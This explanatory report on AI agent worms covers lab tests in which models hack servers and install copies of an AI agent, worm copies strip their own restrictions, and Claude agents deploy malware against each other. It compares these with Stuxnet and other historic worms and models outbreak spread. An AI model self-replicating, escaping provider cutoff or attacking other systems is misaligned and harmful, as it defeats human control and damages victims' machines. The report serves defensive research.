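### Copying the model as well

Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, tested whether a model could break into a server and install a complete copy of an AI agent there. The copy had to include the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), the software that runs the model, and the harness. The researchers counted an attempt as successful if the new copy answered requests (Air, Volkov and colleagues, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, 2026).

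The open-weight Qwen models copied themselves. The Claude and GPT models installed a Qwen model instead, because they could not copy their own weights, which Anthropic and OpenAI keep private. They also used a different harness, so the comparison between the two groups is approximate.

| Attacking model | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success without refusals | Success in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
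| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% | 27% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% | 72% |

The percentages Palisade emphasises leave out refusals. That is reasonable for measuring ability, and an attacker can often get an open-weight model to stop refusing. For a hosted model, the last column, which includes refusals, is a better guide to what happened when someone asked it to attack.

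Breaking in was easier than copying for most models. The larger Qwen model gained full control of the server in 64% of the runs in which it did not refuse, but produced a working copy in only 19%. Many of its attempts failed when it handed the copying to a second agent.

Air and colleagues then tested whether the copies could attack further servers. With the larger Qwen model, the success rate was 19% for the first copy, 9% for the second and 6% for the third, each time starting from a successful copy. Without retries, about one chain in a thousand would get through all three. In a separate demonstration, the smaller Qwen3.6-27B completed a chain, spreading from a machine in Canada to others in the US, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes. Nobody intervened after the first instruction. This single success shows that such a chain is possible but isn't enough to estimate how often one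 would succeed.

Each server had one simple flaw, no defences and a powerful GPU, and the researchers told the agent where to find it. The web application on each server also stored a login for the server itself, which is rare in practice. Air and colleagues think the hardest part for a real worm would be finding vulnerable servers with suitable GPUs.

A real worm would also have to move a lot of data, because the larger Qwen model's files take up about 119 gigabytes. Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine* quotes Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive security, who compared the test environments to "soft jelly" and said that such large transfers would be very easy to notice on a company network. Air and colleagues reply that companies working with AI routinely move large models. O'Reilly's objection is therefore stronger for ordinary offices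 than for AI laboratories and cloud providers, which also have the most suitable GPUs.

### Fifteen television boxes

On 12 October 2026, Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, published a study of whether a worm could carry its model onto cheap household devices. Tom's Hardware reported in *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* that the team tested parts of the process separately.

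In one test, the researchers split a model with 26 billion parameters across 15 off-brand Android television boxes that cost about $55 each. The model ran, but it produced only 0.39 tokens (word fragments) per second. At that rate, writing a 1,000-token plan would take about 43 minutes.

In another test, a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, was told to get itself running on unfamiliar hardware, and it succeeded on eight of nine types. It did better when each new copy could read notes from earlier copies. The success rate rose from 45% in the first generation to between 61% and 84% in later generations, according to Centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus*.

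The test that came closest to a worm used eight simulated Android devices in Google's cloud. An agent running GLM-5.2 spread to all eight in four of five trials and to seven in the other. But GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters, far too many to run on a television box, so it stayed on a separate server and installed a much smaller model on each device. None of the other open-weight models in the test could complete the cycle without GLM-5.2's help.

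The study did not test the most important combination, a small model that spreads by itself between real household devices. It also left out most of the break-in. According to Scripps News' *AI could soon spread through cheap smart devices, Anthropic warns*, the researchers had removed password protection from the simulated devices and acknowledge that the results are a best case for the worm.

Michael Bailey, a professor at Georgia Tech who has studied worms since the early 2000s, raised both problems in Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*. He called the self-replicating label "somewhat of a misnomer" and expects a real version to install on each device a small program that takes instructions from elsewhere in the network. The Toronto worm already works partly this way, since its copies on small devices depend on a model on another machine. He also said that earlier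 malware ran on many kinds of device, but a person had to adapt it to each one. He thinks AI could take over that work and change the economics of attacks, but he doesn't think Anthropic demonstrated this convincingly.

Varun Chandrasekaran of the University of Illinois told AFP, in a report carried by The Herald, that the findings were unsurprising and matched other recent work, but that nobody had verified them independently. He thinks people who use AI to improve their attacks are currently a bigger threat than AI systems that go rogue.

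Anthropic projects that by the end of 2026, small models will be able to do what GLM-5.2 did if they keep improving at their past rate. Chris Canal, whose company EquiStamp evaluates models for AI laboratories and governments, told Engadget he would have guessed the summer of 2027. Better models would not make the boxes any faster, so neither date is a forecast of when such a worm will appear. Centrum.cz reports that Anthropic estimates a fleet the size of Kimwolf, a botnet that took over more than two million devices, would have room for about 133,000 copies of a model. Together, the copies would have the computing power of at most about 40 high-end H100 GPUs, so more than 3,000 copies would share the equivalent of each GPU.

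### Claude agents that attacked one another

A coding agent may write self-copying code even when nobody has asked for a worm. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed a test in which Claude agents with conflicting tasks deployed such code against one another. According to ThaiCERT's *Researchers Find AI Agents Creating Malware to Attack Each Other* (2026), three groups of agents worked on a virtual machine, each instructed to convert a Python system into a different programming language. The groups began attacking one another for control of the workspace.

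The agents had ordinary programming work, so this test is closer to a developer's daily use of Claude than the other tests are. But fighting over a shared workspace is very different from spreading to strangers' machines, and the conflict came from the agents' instructions, not from an outside attacker.

SecurityWeek reports another Anthropic finding that could matter more for prompt worms. Agents tended to abandon information that only they had when the rest of the group appeared to agree on something else. A clean agent surrounded by infected ones might therefore go along with them even if it had good reason to be suspicious.

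### Why a model provider can't cut it off

When malware uses a hosted model, every request passes through the provider, which can refuse it or close the account. A worm that carries an open-weight model runs it on its victims' computers, so its requests never reach a provider. The company that published the model could withdraw the download, but existing copies would still work. In most of Palisade's successful runs, the new copy received its weights directly from the attacking machine. In a smaller share, the agent downloaded them from Hugging Face, a model-hosting site that could in principle have blocked the download.

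Training a model to refuse doesn't solve the problem, because whoever controls an open-weight model can train the refusals away. Canal told Engadget that there are many ideas for lasting safeguards but "nothing robust so far". The Toronto team blocked its worm from using any hosted-model keys it might find, to show that the worm could work without a provider. A worm that relied on stolen keys would be easier to interrupt, since providers could cancel them.

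The owners of infected machines can still remove such a worm or block its traffic. The worm also needs a machine that can run its model. The Toronto worm's model needs 80 gigabytes of GPU memory, which is probably more than Ines's laptop has, so a copy there would have to contact an infected machine elsewhere, and her employer could block that connection. Cutting the worm off from its model is harder once it has infected several machines that can run it, because the Toronto worm could redirect its requests if one went offline.

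### What this means for a worm that uses the victim's own agent

A worm that used Ines's coding agent would have the agent's tools, her credentials, and probably a more capable model than it could carry, so it would not have to move a large model or find a GPU. In Palisade's tests, Claude Opus 4.6 installed a working copy far more often than either Qwen model did.

But Palisade's success rates don't transfer to that case. Palisade gave its agents the task directly and let them run every command without approval. A worm that relied on prompt injection would have to persuade an agent working on something else, within whatever permissions Ines had set. The Nx malware avoided this problem by starting victims' agents itself, though only to search for secrets. A worm could use the same method to ask where to spread next, but the requests would go through the victim's account, and the provider could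 refuse them or cut off access.

An attacker therefore has to choose between a stronger model that a provider can cut off and a weaker one that it can't. Many attackers may need neither, since ChainDrop spread with a fixed program and stolen credentials. A model would be more useful when the stolen credentials stop working and the worm has to find another way onto the next machine.

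## How does it differ from Stuxnet and other earlier worms?

Unlike earlier worms, a prompt worm spreads through instructions in ordinary language that a program follows, and a model-driven worm writes its own attack for each machine. Most other features of agent worms appeared in earlier worms. The Morris worm used trusted logins in 1988, and NotPetya spread with credentials taken from computers' memory in 2017. Stuxnet could spread when an engineer opened an infected project file, much as Miasma did when a developer opened an infected repository.

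### Stuxnet

Stuxnet was a worm built to sabotage uranium centrifuges at Natanz, in Iran. The Belarusian antivirus company VirusBlokAda reported it in June 2010, at least a year after it began to spread. Falliere, O Murchu and Chien analyzed the code for Symantec in *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (2011). In *To Kill a Centrifuge*, Langner (2013) used the code and evidence about the plant to work out what the attackers intended.

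The computers that engineers use to program industrial controllers often have no internet connection, so Stuxnet needed a person to carry it to them. It copied itself to removable drives, and from March 2010 it ran as soon as somebody viewed an infected drive's contents in Windows. It spread across local networks through a flaw in the Windows print service, a second flaw, which Microsoft had patched in 2008, and any shared folders the user's account could open. It also logged in to Siemens database servers with a password that Siemens had built into the software.

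Stuxnet also spread through project files for Step 7, the Siemens program for configuring controllers. Opening an infected project started the worm. McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues found in *Stuxnet 0.5* that the oldest known version, in circulation by November 2007, spread only this way.

The later versions of Stuxnet exploited four Windows flaws that Microsoft had not yet patched, two for spreading and two for gaining administrator rights. A security magazine had described one of them, the print-service flaw, in April 2009, though people often call all four previously unknown. The attackers also stole signing certificates, which companies use to vouch for their software, from the hardware makers Realtek and JMicron. The certificate authority Verisign revoked Realtek's certificate on 16 July 2010, and a day later the antivirus company Eset identified a Stuxnet file signed with JMicron's.

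Stuxnet infected ordinary office computers but sabotaged only controllers whose configuration matched its target. One routine closed valves to raise the pressure inside the centrifuges while it replayed earlier sensor readings to the control system. A later, simpler routine sped the rotors up from 63,000 to 84,600 revolutions a minute for 15 minutes. About a month later, it slowed them almost to a stop and sped them up again. Langner thinks the attackers wanted to wear the centrifuges out gradually and make the Iranian engineers doubt their competence. He estimates that Stuxnet set the nuclear programme back by two years, though outsiders don't know how many controllers it infected.

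The worm also had built-in limits. It deleted itself from a removable drive after the drive had infected three computers, it never tried random internet addresses, and it was set to stop infecting computers after 24 June 2012. It still spread far beyond Natanz. By late September 2010, Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected computers, about 60% of them in Iran. Symantec also used a sample of recovered copies to trace 12,000 infections back to ten initial ones at five organisations.

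Langner argues that Stuxnet spread beyond Natanz through contractors who worked there and carried the worm to their other clients. Contractors probably also brought it into the plant, since they had legitimate access and weaker security than the plant itself. Langner rejects the popular story that a programming error let Stuxnet escape when an engineer's laptop caught it from an infected controller, because the controllers held only the sabotage code, which could not infect a laptop.

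Symantec estimated that Stuxnet took five to ten core developers about six months, not counting testers and managers. Langner adds that the attackers must have tested it on a working set of centrifuges with real uranium gas, which only a state could have arranged. He attributes more than half of the development cost to hiding the attack, so he argues that a copycat who attacked easier targets and didn't mind being discovered could spend much less.

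No single measure stopped Stuxnet. Microsoft patched three of the four flaws between August and October 2010. In August, Iran blocked the servers through which the attackers monitored and updated the worm, but the copies already inside carried everything they needed and kept working. Patches did little to protect the controllers, because Stuxnet attacked them through the product's normal features. Siemens took two years to fix one of the weaknesses in its engineering software. The attackers couldn't have called off the attack either, because the worm had no way to remove its code from an infected controller. The final limit on new infections was the worm's own end date.

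### The Morris worm, WannaCry and NotPetya

The Morris worm, written by Robert T. Morris, began to spread on 2 November 1988 and infected thousands of the roughly 60,000 computers then on the internet. It had no payload, but it infected the same machines repeatedly until some were too overloaded to work.

*The Internet Worm Incident* (Spafford, 1991) describes how the worm exploited two software flaws and abused logins in two ways. First, it guessed passwords from people's names, a list of 432 words and the machine's own dictionary, then tried each password it found on the same person's accounts elsewhere. Some sites reported that it quickly found more than half of their passwords. Second, it looked for trusted logins, which let users of one machine log in to another without a password, and used them to copy itself "as if it were an authorized user".

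On the afternoon after the outbreak began, staff at Purdue University found that machines with a repaired mail program had been reinfected, because the repair blocked only one of the ways the worm spread. Spafford recommended replacing trusted logins with a system that uses keys that expire regularly. GitHub's advice to replace stored secrets with short-lived tokens follows the same principle.

WannaCry, a ransomware worm that spread in May 2017, encrypted victims' files and demanded payment to restore them. Guan and colleagues cite it as the standard example of a fixed worm. It encrypted hundreds of thousands of systems within days and disrupted Britain's National Health Service. It spread through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched about two months earlier.

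NotPetya followed on 27 June. Microsoft (2017) found evidence that some infections started with the legitimate updater of MEDoc, a Ukrainian tax accounting program. More than 12,500 machines in Ukraine encountered NotPetya, and it reached 64 other countries. Guan and colleagues cite an estimate of more than $10 billion in damage worldwide.

Once inside an organisation, NotPetya could spread through the same flaw as WannaCry and a second one fixed by the same patch. It could also copy passwords from the machine's memory or use the user's active session, then run itself on other machines with Windows' ordinary administration tools. Microsoft notes that it could take over only accounts that were logged in at the time. That was often enough, because many people logged in as administrators and kept sessions open on several machines.

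Guan and colleagues write that patching a worm's fixed set of flaws has so far been enough to interrupt its spread. That fits WannaCry but not NotPetya, which could infect a fully patched computer if an infected one on the same network held a login for it.

### The worms side by side

The entries for package worms come from real outbreaks. Those for prompt worms and model-driven worms come mostly from laboratory tests.

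| | Morris | Stuxnet | WannaCry | NotPetya | Package worm | Prompt worm | Model-driven worm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Way in | Two software flaws, guessed passwords, trusted logins | Removable drives, local networks, project files | A Windows flaw | A software update, then flaws and stolen logins | Packages and repositories | Text that an agent reads | Whatever weakness the model finds |
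| Authority used | The attacked program's, or a user's login | The user's, or administrator rights gained through flaws | The attacked service's | That of logged-in users, often administrators | The developer's credentials | The agent's permissions | Whatever it gains on each machine |
| Trigger | Automatic | Viewing a drive or opening a project; automatic on networks | Automatic | The update, then automatic | Installing a package, opening a project or running a build | The agent reading the text | Automatic |
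| Targeting | Any reachable machine of two types | Spread broadly, but sabotaged only matching equipment | Any unpatched Windows machine it could reach | Windows machines on the same network | Anything the credentials can change | Any agent that reads the infected agent's output | Any machine it can reach |
| Variation between copies | Same methods, random order of targets | Same methods; copies could update one another | Same attack | Same methods | Same methods until the author releases a new version | Wording can change as models pass it on | A new attack for each machine |
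| Skill needed | One author who knew the systems well | A state's resources | Moderate, with a leaked attack to build on | High, even with leaked attacks | Moderate, and lower since code became public | Wording that many models will obey | High for the first author; lower for anyone who gets the code |
| What a patch achieves | Closes one of several routes | Closes the Windows flaws but not the misuse of normal features | Protects the patched machine | Closes the flaws but not the stolen logins | Little, if the worm uses valid credentials | Can close a route in one product, but not the underlying confusion | Closes one weakness; the model can look for others |
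| What it depends on | Machines that trust each other or have the flaws | Siemens equipment, for the sabotage | Unpatched machines | Shared logins or unpatched machines | Registries, code hosts and working credentials | A model that complies | Hardware that can run a model, or access to a hosted one |

The skill ratings are rough. In a follow-up analysis, Microsoft (2017) called NotPetya's spreading steps "sophisticated and well tested", but the Shadow Brokers group had already leaked the attacks on the two Windows flaws, so its developers did not have to discover those flaws.

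### Which differences are new?

The weakest claim to novelty is that agent worms need no software flaw, because earlier worms also spread through features that worked as designed. The Morris worm used trusted logins, and NotPetya used legitimate tools to run itself on other machines. Langner wrote of industrial systems in 2013 that "the worst vulnerabilities are not bugs, they are features", partly because a manufacturer can't quickly patch a feature. Morris and NotPetya also exploited flaws, which a package worm doesn't need to do. But Shai-Hulud, a package worm, already spread without exploiting flaws in 2025, when coding agents had no documented part in it.

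Intruders have long exploited access that owners grant on purpose. Spafford says that trusted logins had often let intruders in before 1988 and that people kept them because they were so convenient. Developers give agents broad permissions for much the same reason. However, an intruder had to control a trusted machine before using its logins. With a coding agent, a stranger may be able to use a developer's login by posting a bug report that the agent reads.

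Agent worms' use of plain-language instructions is a bigger change. Some earlier worms used plain language, but to persuade people. The Morris worm did get a program to treat text as commands. The mail program it attacked had a debugging option that let testers enter commands in place of a recipient's address, and many suppliers and administrators had left it switched on. Programmers could fix this by making the program reject anything that wasn't in the format of an address, but no format distinguishes an instruction in English from a description of one.

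Prompt worms are new in this way, and so are package worms that leave written instructions for an agent. A hook is not, because it is an ordinary command in a settings file, and the agent's software runs it much as Step 7 ran the code in an infected project.

Earlier worms also varied their behaviour, so variation in an agent worm is new only if a model generates it. The Morris worm attacked machines in random order and tried another method when one failed. Stuxnet chose among its techniques according to the version of Windows and the antivirus software it found. In both cases the author had written every option in advance. A worm could carry many more options, such as the ready-made attacks in Metasploit, a program for security testers. Guan and colleagues argue that such a worm still couldn't interpret an unexpected result and work out a different approach.

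Their worm could do this to some extent. When they weighted each machine equally, it broke in 52% of the time where the weakness was a catalogued software flaw and 55% where it was a more general one, such as a default password or an exposed interface. General weaknesses differ from one machine to the next, so a prewritten attack is much less likely to fit them. These results come from a network without defences, but they are good evidence that a model adds an ability fixed worms don't have.

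Lemmer-Webber expects varying behaviour to make agent worms harder to detect. This is likely true for antivirus software that looks for known code. But the Toronto worm left consistent traces even though its attacks differed, including connections on unusual network ports and the same credentials reused across machines. Guan and colleagues hadn't tried to hide the worm, and they warn that an attacker could use the same model to work out how to avoid detection.

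An agent worm's author has less work to do to cover several systems. The Morris worm could already infect both Sun and VAX computers, but its author had to build a separate version for each, and one of his attacks gained access only to VAX machines and crashed the targeted program on Suns. Stuxnet would not run on 64-bit Windows. The Toronto worm attacked Linux, Windows and small devices without a prewritten attack for each, and in Zha and Wang's tests the same text infected agents built on different frameworks.

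### Is it only a credential problem?

Sceptics say agent worms are a familiar problem that familiar defences will deal with. TechTarget's *Researchers build autonomous AI worm that can reason and adapt* put the Toronto results to three executives at security and software companies. One of them, Trevor Horwitz of TrustNet, sees AI worms as a development of known problems, such as automated malware, poorly divided networks and weak control over logins, rather than a new category of risk. He expects real networks to be harder to spread through than a laboratory because of their old systems, inconsistent settings and security tools. In the near term, he thinks attackers are more likely to use AI to improve parts of an attack, such as choosing a target or writing a deceptive email.

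Mike Wilkes of Aikido Security said that "all the boring controls remain the path to mitigation". His list includes removing default passwords, dividing networks into separate parts, and giving people and programs only the access they need. He also advised against buying products advertised as protection from AI malware. That advice is more credible because his company sells security software.

The outbreaks so far support the sceptics. Package worms have spread with stolen credentials and fixed programs. NotPetya had already started an outbreak through a trusted update, but it used the update only to get in. A package worm also spreads through updates, publishing a new infected release from the account of each maintainer whose credentials it steals, and a fixed program can do this without AI.

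Lemmer-Webber replies that an agent is hard to contain in a sandbox because it is a confused deputy, a program that can be tricked into misusing its own access. If a stranger's text misleads the agent, its requests will still pass a login check because they come from the right account.

The Cline compromise is the best real-world evidence for her view, since a stranger's text in a GitHub issue title led to a malicious release. It was a single incident, though, and not a worm. One of Wilkes's boring controls, limiting what the issue-sorting agent could reach, would also have helped. The sceptics are therefore right about much of the remedy, but their description of the problem leaves out how an attacker with no credentials can use someone else's.

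Guan and colleagues also argue that AI could lower the cost of attacks. Until now, an attacker could pay skilled people to tailor an attack to one target, or release a worm that reached many targets but worked only on those with the right flaw. A model-driven worm could tailor its attacks to many targets while running on its victims' computers. Falling skill requirements are not unique to AI. In 2013, Langner warned that programmers would package Stuxnet's methods into tools that less skilled attackers could use, which would also lower the cost. But a packaged tool contains only the attacks that somebody put into it, so Guan and colleagues' argument depends on models becoming reliable enough to write new attacks themselves.

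### What agent worms lose

An agent worm is usually less reliable than a worm with fixed code. A prompt worm fails if the model refuses its instructions or rewords its text too much, a risk WannaCry didn't face because its attack didn't depend on persuasion. Most of the Toronto worm's attempts to break in failed. It also needed hundreds of calls to the model for each target, which gives defenders more time to notice it. Guan and colleagues expect this advantage to shrink as models get faster.

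An attacker also has less control over a model-driven worm. Stuxnet's limit of three computers per drive and its end date were part of a fixed program, so every copy followed them. Copies of the Toronto worm sometimes removed their own restrictions. An attacker who wanted to hit one factory and leave others alone would have good reason to prefer a fixed program.

Package worms are more exposed than Stuxnet was, because any security company can inspect what is published on a public registry but not what is spreading on a private network. Somebody submitted an early copy of Stuxnet to a public malware-scanning service in 2007, and according to Langner nobody recognised it for six years. Researchers spotted the infected Tensorlake release within minutes, though that was unusually quick.

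Agent worms also depend more on outside companies, so a registry, code host or model provider can interrupt their spread. Stuxnet kept working after Iran had cut it off from its operators, and a contractor's laptop or drive could carry it to computers with no internet connection. A coding agent that relies on a hosted model couldn't run on those computers.

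## How fast could one spread, and what makes it die out?

An agent worm dies out unless each infected machine infects more than one other on average. Epidemiologists call that average the reproduction number, or R. How fast the worm spreads depends on both R and how long each new infection takes. For a worm in a package or repository, most of that time is spent waiting for somebody to install the package or open the repository, which could take minutes on a busy build server or weeks on a laptop. Nobody has published a measured R for an agent worm in the wild.

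### Epidemic models of malware

Jeffrey Kephart and Steve White of IBM began adapting the mathematics of infectious disease to computer viruses in 1991. White, Kephart and Chess (1995), in *Computer Viruses*, describe a virus's spread with two rates. The birth rate is how often an infected computer infects another, and the death rate is how often somebody finds an infection and removes it. If the birth rate is lower than the death rate, the virus may reach a few machines but will die out. If it is higher, the virus can spread widely, though it may still die out by chance while only a few machines have it. R is the birth rate divided by the death rate. If an infected machine infects another every two days and stays infected for six days, R is 3.

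These models helped explain why most viruses of the time never became common. IBM monitored several hundred thousand PCs for six years and saw fewer than 10% of the thousands of known DOS viruses in real incidents. *Measuring and modeling computer virus prevalence* (1993) attributes this partly to birth rates that were too low. Even the successful viruses took months or years to become widespread, according to White and colleagues because people shared software mostly within small groups. Once most of a group is infected, the virus mainly reaches machines that already have it. An agent worm would slow down in the same way inside Ines's company, where her colleagues all write to the same few repositories, but her public date library could carry it to developers with no other connection to the company.

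A virus can also decline without anyone fighting it. Brain, one of the first DOS viruses, spread when people started their PCs from infected floppy disks, and it became rare after most PCs started from hard disks.

Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, modelled faster worms that attack random internet addresses:

da/dt = K × a × (1 − a)

Here *a* is the share of vulnerable machines that the worm has infected, and K is how many others one infected machine can infect per hour at the start. The term (1 − *a*) is the share still uninfected, so growth is nearly exponential at first and slows as targets run out. For Code Red, which attacked Microsoft web servers in July 2001, K was about 1.8. An earlier version had barely spread because a bug made its copies try the same sequences of addresses. The equation has no death rate. That was reasonable for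 an outbreak that lasted less than a day but wouldn't suit a package worm, because a registry may remove an infected release within hours.

### An invented outbreak

For an agent worm that spreads through packages and repositories, R is the product of four quantities:

- reach: how many packages or repositories an infected account can change
- exposure: how many new machines install or open each one before somebody removes the infected copy
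- the chance that the copy runs on such a machine
- the chance that the machine holds a reusable credential with write access to something other people use

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the average infected account can change 5 packages or repositories, and 40 new machines install or open each one in time, for a total of 200 machines. The worm runs on 5% of them, or 10, and 30% of those, or 3, hold a suitable credential.

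R = 5 × 40 × 0.05 × 0.3 = 3

Starting from Ines's laptop, the worm reaches 3 machines that can pass it on in the first generation, 9 in the second, 27 in the third and 81 in the fourth. Counting machines that can't pass it on, it would run on 270 in the fourth generation, and it could steal secrets or delete files on all of them.

If the registry and the code host remove infected copies sooner and cut exposure by 80%, from 40 machines to 8, R falls to 0.6. One infection then leads to a total of 1 + 0.6 + 0.36 + ... = 1 ÷ (1 − 0.6), or about 2.5 infections, including the original. The worm would still run on about six machines, so it can hurt several people even if the outbreak doesn't grow.

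Because the quantities multiply, two partial measures can together stop a worm that neither would stop alone. If R is 3, halving exposure lowers it to 1.5, and the worm keeps spreading. Also halving the share of machines with a suitable credential lowers R to 0.75, and the worm dies out.

A destructive payload can also lower R by disabling a machine before the worm has spread from it, or by making the owner investigate. The second version of Shai-Hulud largely avoided this because, according to Matsuoka, it was set to destroy the user's files only if it could neither spread nor send out what it had stolen.

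### How many machines need protection?

If machines are protected at random, an outbreak stops growing once the protected share reaches 1 − 1/R. At an R of 3, protecting two thirds of machines means each infected machine infects only one other on average, and any further protection makes the outbreak shrink. The share needed is half at an R of 2 and 90% at an R of 10. A machine counts as protected if the worm can't run there or can't find a credential to spread with.

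Repairs to vulnerable servers seem to have slowed Code Red without stopping it. The worm stopped spreading at midnight on 19 July 2001, as programmed, but some infected machines with wrong clocks kept it alive until it became active again on 1 August. By then its growth rate had fallen from 1.8 to about 0.7 per hour, which Staniford and colleagues take as a sign that owners had repaired more than half of the vulnerable servers. Because the worm still spread, its R must have been above 1. If repairs cut R in the same proportion as the growth rate, the original R must have been above 2.6.

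An outbreak can also restart after it seems to be over, as Code Red did. The infected branches that Miasma left in neglected repositories could start another, and so could a stolen publishing token that nobody has revoked.

### Why an average can mislead

A different worm could also have an R of 3 if 99 of every 100 infected machines infected nobody and the hundredth, which belonged to a popular maintainer, infected 300. About 99% of outbreaks that started on a random machine would die out. If every machine were instead expected to infect about three others, and the actual number varied only by chance, the figure would be about 6%. But an outbreak that reached a popular maintainer's machine would spread to 300 machines at once, and about three of those would be able to do the same.

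The best defence also changes, because protecting a random two thirds of machines would leave a third of the popular maintainers exposed, while protecting only the popular maintainers, 1% of the total, would stop the worm. Real package use is closer to this lopsided case than to the even one, since the first ChainDrop victim's credentials alone covered packages with more than a billion downloads a month.

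Multiplying averages can also give the wrong R. Suppose half of all infected accounts can change 1 package with 10 new users, and the other half can change 9 packages with 70 new users each. Average reach is still 5 and average exposure is still 40, so their product is 200 machines per infected account. The true average is 320, because the accounts that can change more packages also have more new users per package. With the other two quantities unchanged, R would be 4.8 instead of 3.

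Early virus models assumed that every computer was equally likely to meet every other. *Threshold Conditions for Arbitrary Cascade Models on Arbitrary Networks* cites overwhelming evidence that real networks are different. *Got the Flu (or Mumps)?* (Prakash, Chakrabarti and colleagues, 2010) gives a more general rule, in which the threshold depends on the network's largest eigenvalue, a number calculated from the full map of contacts. A few very well-connected members can raise this number far above what the average number of contacts would suggest. To use the rule for an agent worm, researchers would need a map of who can change the code that other people run, including code in private repositories.

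### Spreading along existing access

Slammer and Code Red had to guess addresses, but an agent worm can follow connections that a developer already has, as email viruses did with address books. *Email networks and the spread of computer viruses* (Newman, Forrest and Balthrop, 2002) used address books from a large computer installation to study such a network. Its links have a direction, because a virus can spread from a person to the contacts in their address book but not necessarily back. Likewise, a worm in Ines's library can infect Karim's machine if Karim installs the library, but Karim may have no way to change anything that Ines installs.

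The closest measurement of how far such access reaches comes from remote logins. Remote-login programs keep a list of the machines a user has connected to, so they can recognise those machines next time. In 2004 an intruder used these lists to break into universities, companies and military sites. Schechter, Jung and colleagues then collected the lists from 2,477 accounts on 173 machines for *Inoculating SSH Against Address Harvesting*.

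From a typical starting machine, the lists led to more than 100 others within two steps and to thousands within three. Each entry could save an attacker 10 to 2,000 guesses. The best-connected 5% of users had entries for more than 75% of the machines listed. Of the 447 private login keys in the sample, 61.7% were unencrypted, so anyone who could read the file could use the key.

The step counts are an upper limit for a worm that relies on stolen credentials. They assume the attacker can break into nearly every machine on a list, while a real key might have expired or work on only some of them. The sample is also about two decades old, came from volunteers, and has most of its accounts on just 63 machines. But it shows how quickly a worm could spread through existing access, and how much of that access a few people hold.

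Schechter and colleagues proposed scrambling the stored addresses, and OpenSSH, a widely used remote-login program, added an option to do so. A reply on behalf of the project in the mailing-list thread *known_hosts vulnerability?* warned that an intruder could still find the same addresses elsewhere on the machine. Hiding such a list would help even less against an agent worm, because a user logged in to a code host can normally look up which repositories the account can change.

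### Seconds, days and scheduled turns

In the hypothetical outbreak with an R of 3, nearly 10,000 machines could pass on the worm after eight generations. Reaching that point would take eight hours if each generation lasted an hour, or eight weeks if each lasted a week.

The fastest extreme is Slammer, a worm that attacked Microsoft database software in January 2003, about six months after a patch became available. It fitted into a single network packet, which it sent to random addresses without waiting for a reply. Moore, Paxson and colleagues found in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (2003) that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds in the first minute, compared with about every 37 minutes for Code Red. Slammer infected at least 75,000 machines and reached more than 90% of the vulnerable ones within 10 minutes. Many networks began blocking its traffic within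 an hour, but by then it had infected almost every vulnerable machine.

A package worm can publish hundreds of infected releases in minutes, but it has to wait for people or build servers to install them. This gives defenders time they didn't have with Slammer. Researchers spotted the infected Tensorlake release about 11 minutes after publication, by which time Slammer would have nearly finished spreading. A delay before developers' tools accept a new release would lengthen each generation, and would also lower R if the registry removed the release during the wait.

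Slow spread has an advantage for the attacker, though. Staniford and colleagues described "contagion" worms, which travel only over connections that users make anyway. These would produce almost no unusual traffic, and they argued that such a worm could eventually infect more than 10 million machines through the file-sharing networks of the time. A copy in a rarely opened repository spreads similarly.

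Agents that wake on a schedule don't have to wait for a person to prompt them. Zha and Wang say that the interval between scheduled turns is the main limit on how fast their prompt worm spreads, so with short intervals it could infect every agent within reach in minutes. This is an inference from how the agents work. Zha and Wang don't report how long any of their test infections took.

### A projection for 40,000 agents

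*AgentWorm* forecasts how a prompt worm would spread among 40,000 OpenClaw agents. It assumes that each infected agent contacts five others per cycle and multiplies five by the laboratory success rate. This gives 4.2 new infections per infected agent per cycle for MiniMax M2.5 and 2.0 for Kimi K2.5. The paper calls these figures reproduction numbers, but they are closer to birth rates because an infected agent keeps infecting others in later cycles. If owners clean 5% of infected agents per cycle, 95% to 97% of all agents are infected once the outbreak levels off. If they clean half, 37% to 58% are infected.

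Frequent enough cleanup can end an outbreak in the researchers' model, so the model doesn't support their general conclusion that cleaning up more often can't prevent a large one. With one contact per cycle instead of five, cleaning half the infected agents per cycle ends the outbreak. With five contacts, the model's formula implies that cleaning about 76% per cycle would end it at the average success rate, although few owners would be that attentive. In the model, a cleaned agent can also catch the worm again immediately.

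The five contacts are an assumption, and the success rates are based on up to three attempts per victim. Attacks on Kimi K2.5 succeeded on the first attempt in 22% of trials, which would mean only 1.1 new infections per cycle. A cycle has no fixed length, so the forecast can't be converted into hours or days.

### Which quantities have numbers behind them?

| Quantity | Invented value | What researchers have measured | What they have not measured |
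|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | 5 | The packages that some hijacked accounts could publish | How reach varies among ordinary developers |
| Exposure | 40 | Normal download totals, and removal times for some releases | How many separate machines installed or opened an infected copy in time |
| Chance of running | 5% | Success rates for certain agents and models in laboratory tests | The rate on developers' own machines |
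| Chance of a suitable credential | 30% | Unencrypted login keys in the sample that Schechter and colleagues collected; survey answers about agents' permissions | The share of infected machines that could change something other people use |

Reach is the best documented of the four, but mostly for accounts that made the news because they could reach so many people. Laboratory success rates are a poor guide to the chance that a worm will run in a real outbreak. They leave out developers who use another tool or refuse to trust the folder, but they may also leave out later chances to run, such as the repeated attempts that Guan and colleagues' worm relied on.

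If each invented value could be half or twice as high, R could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 48. Counts of infected packages from real outbreaks do little to narrow this range.

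## What can be done on the developer's machine?

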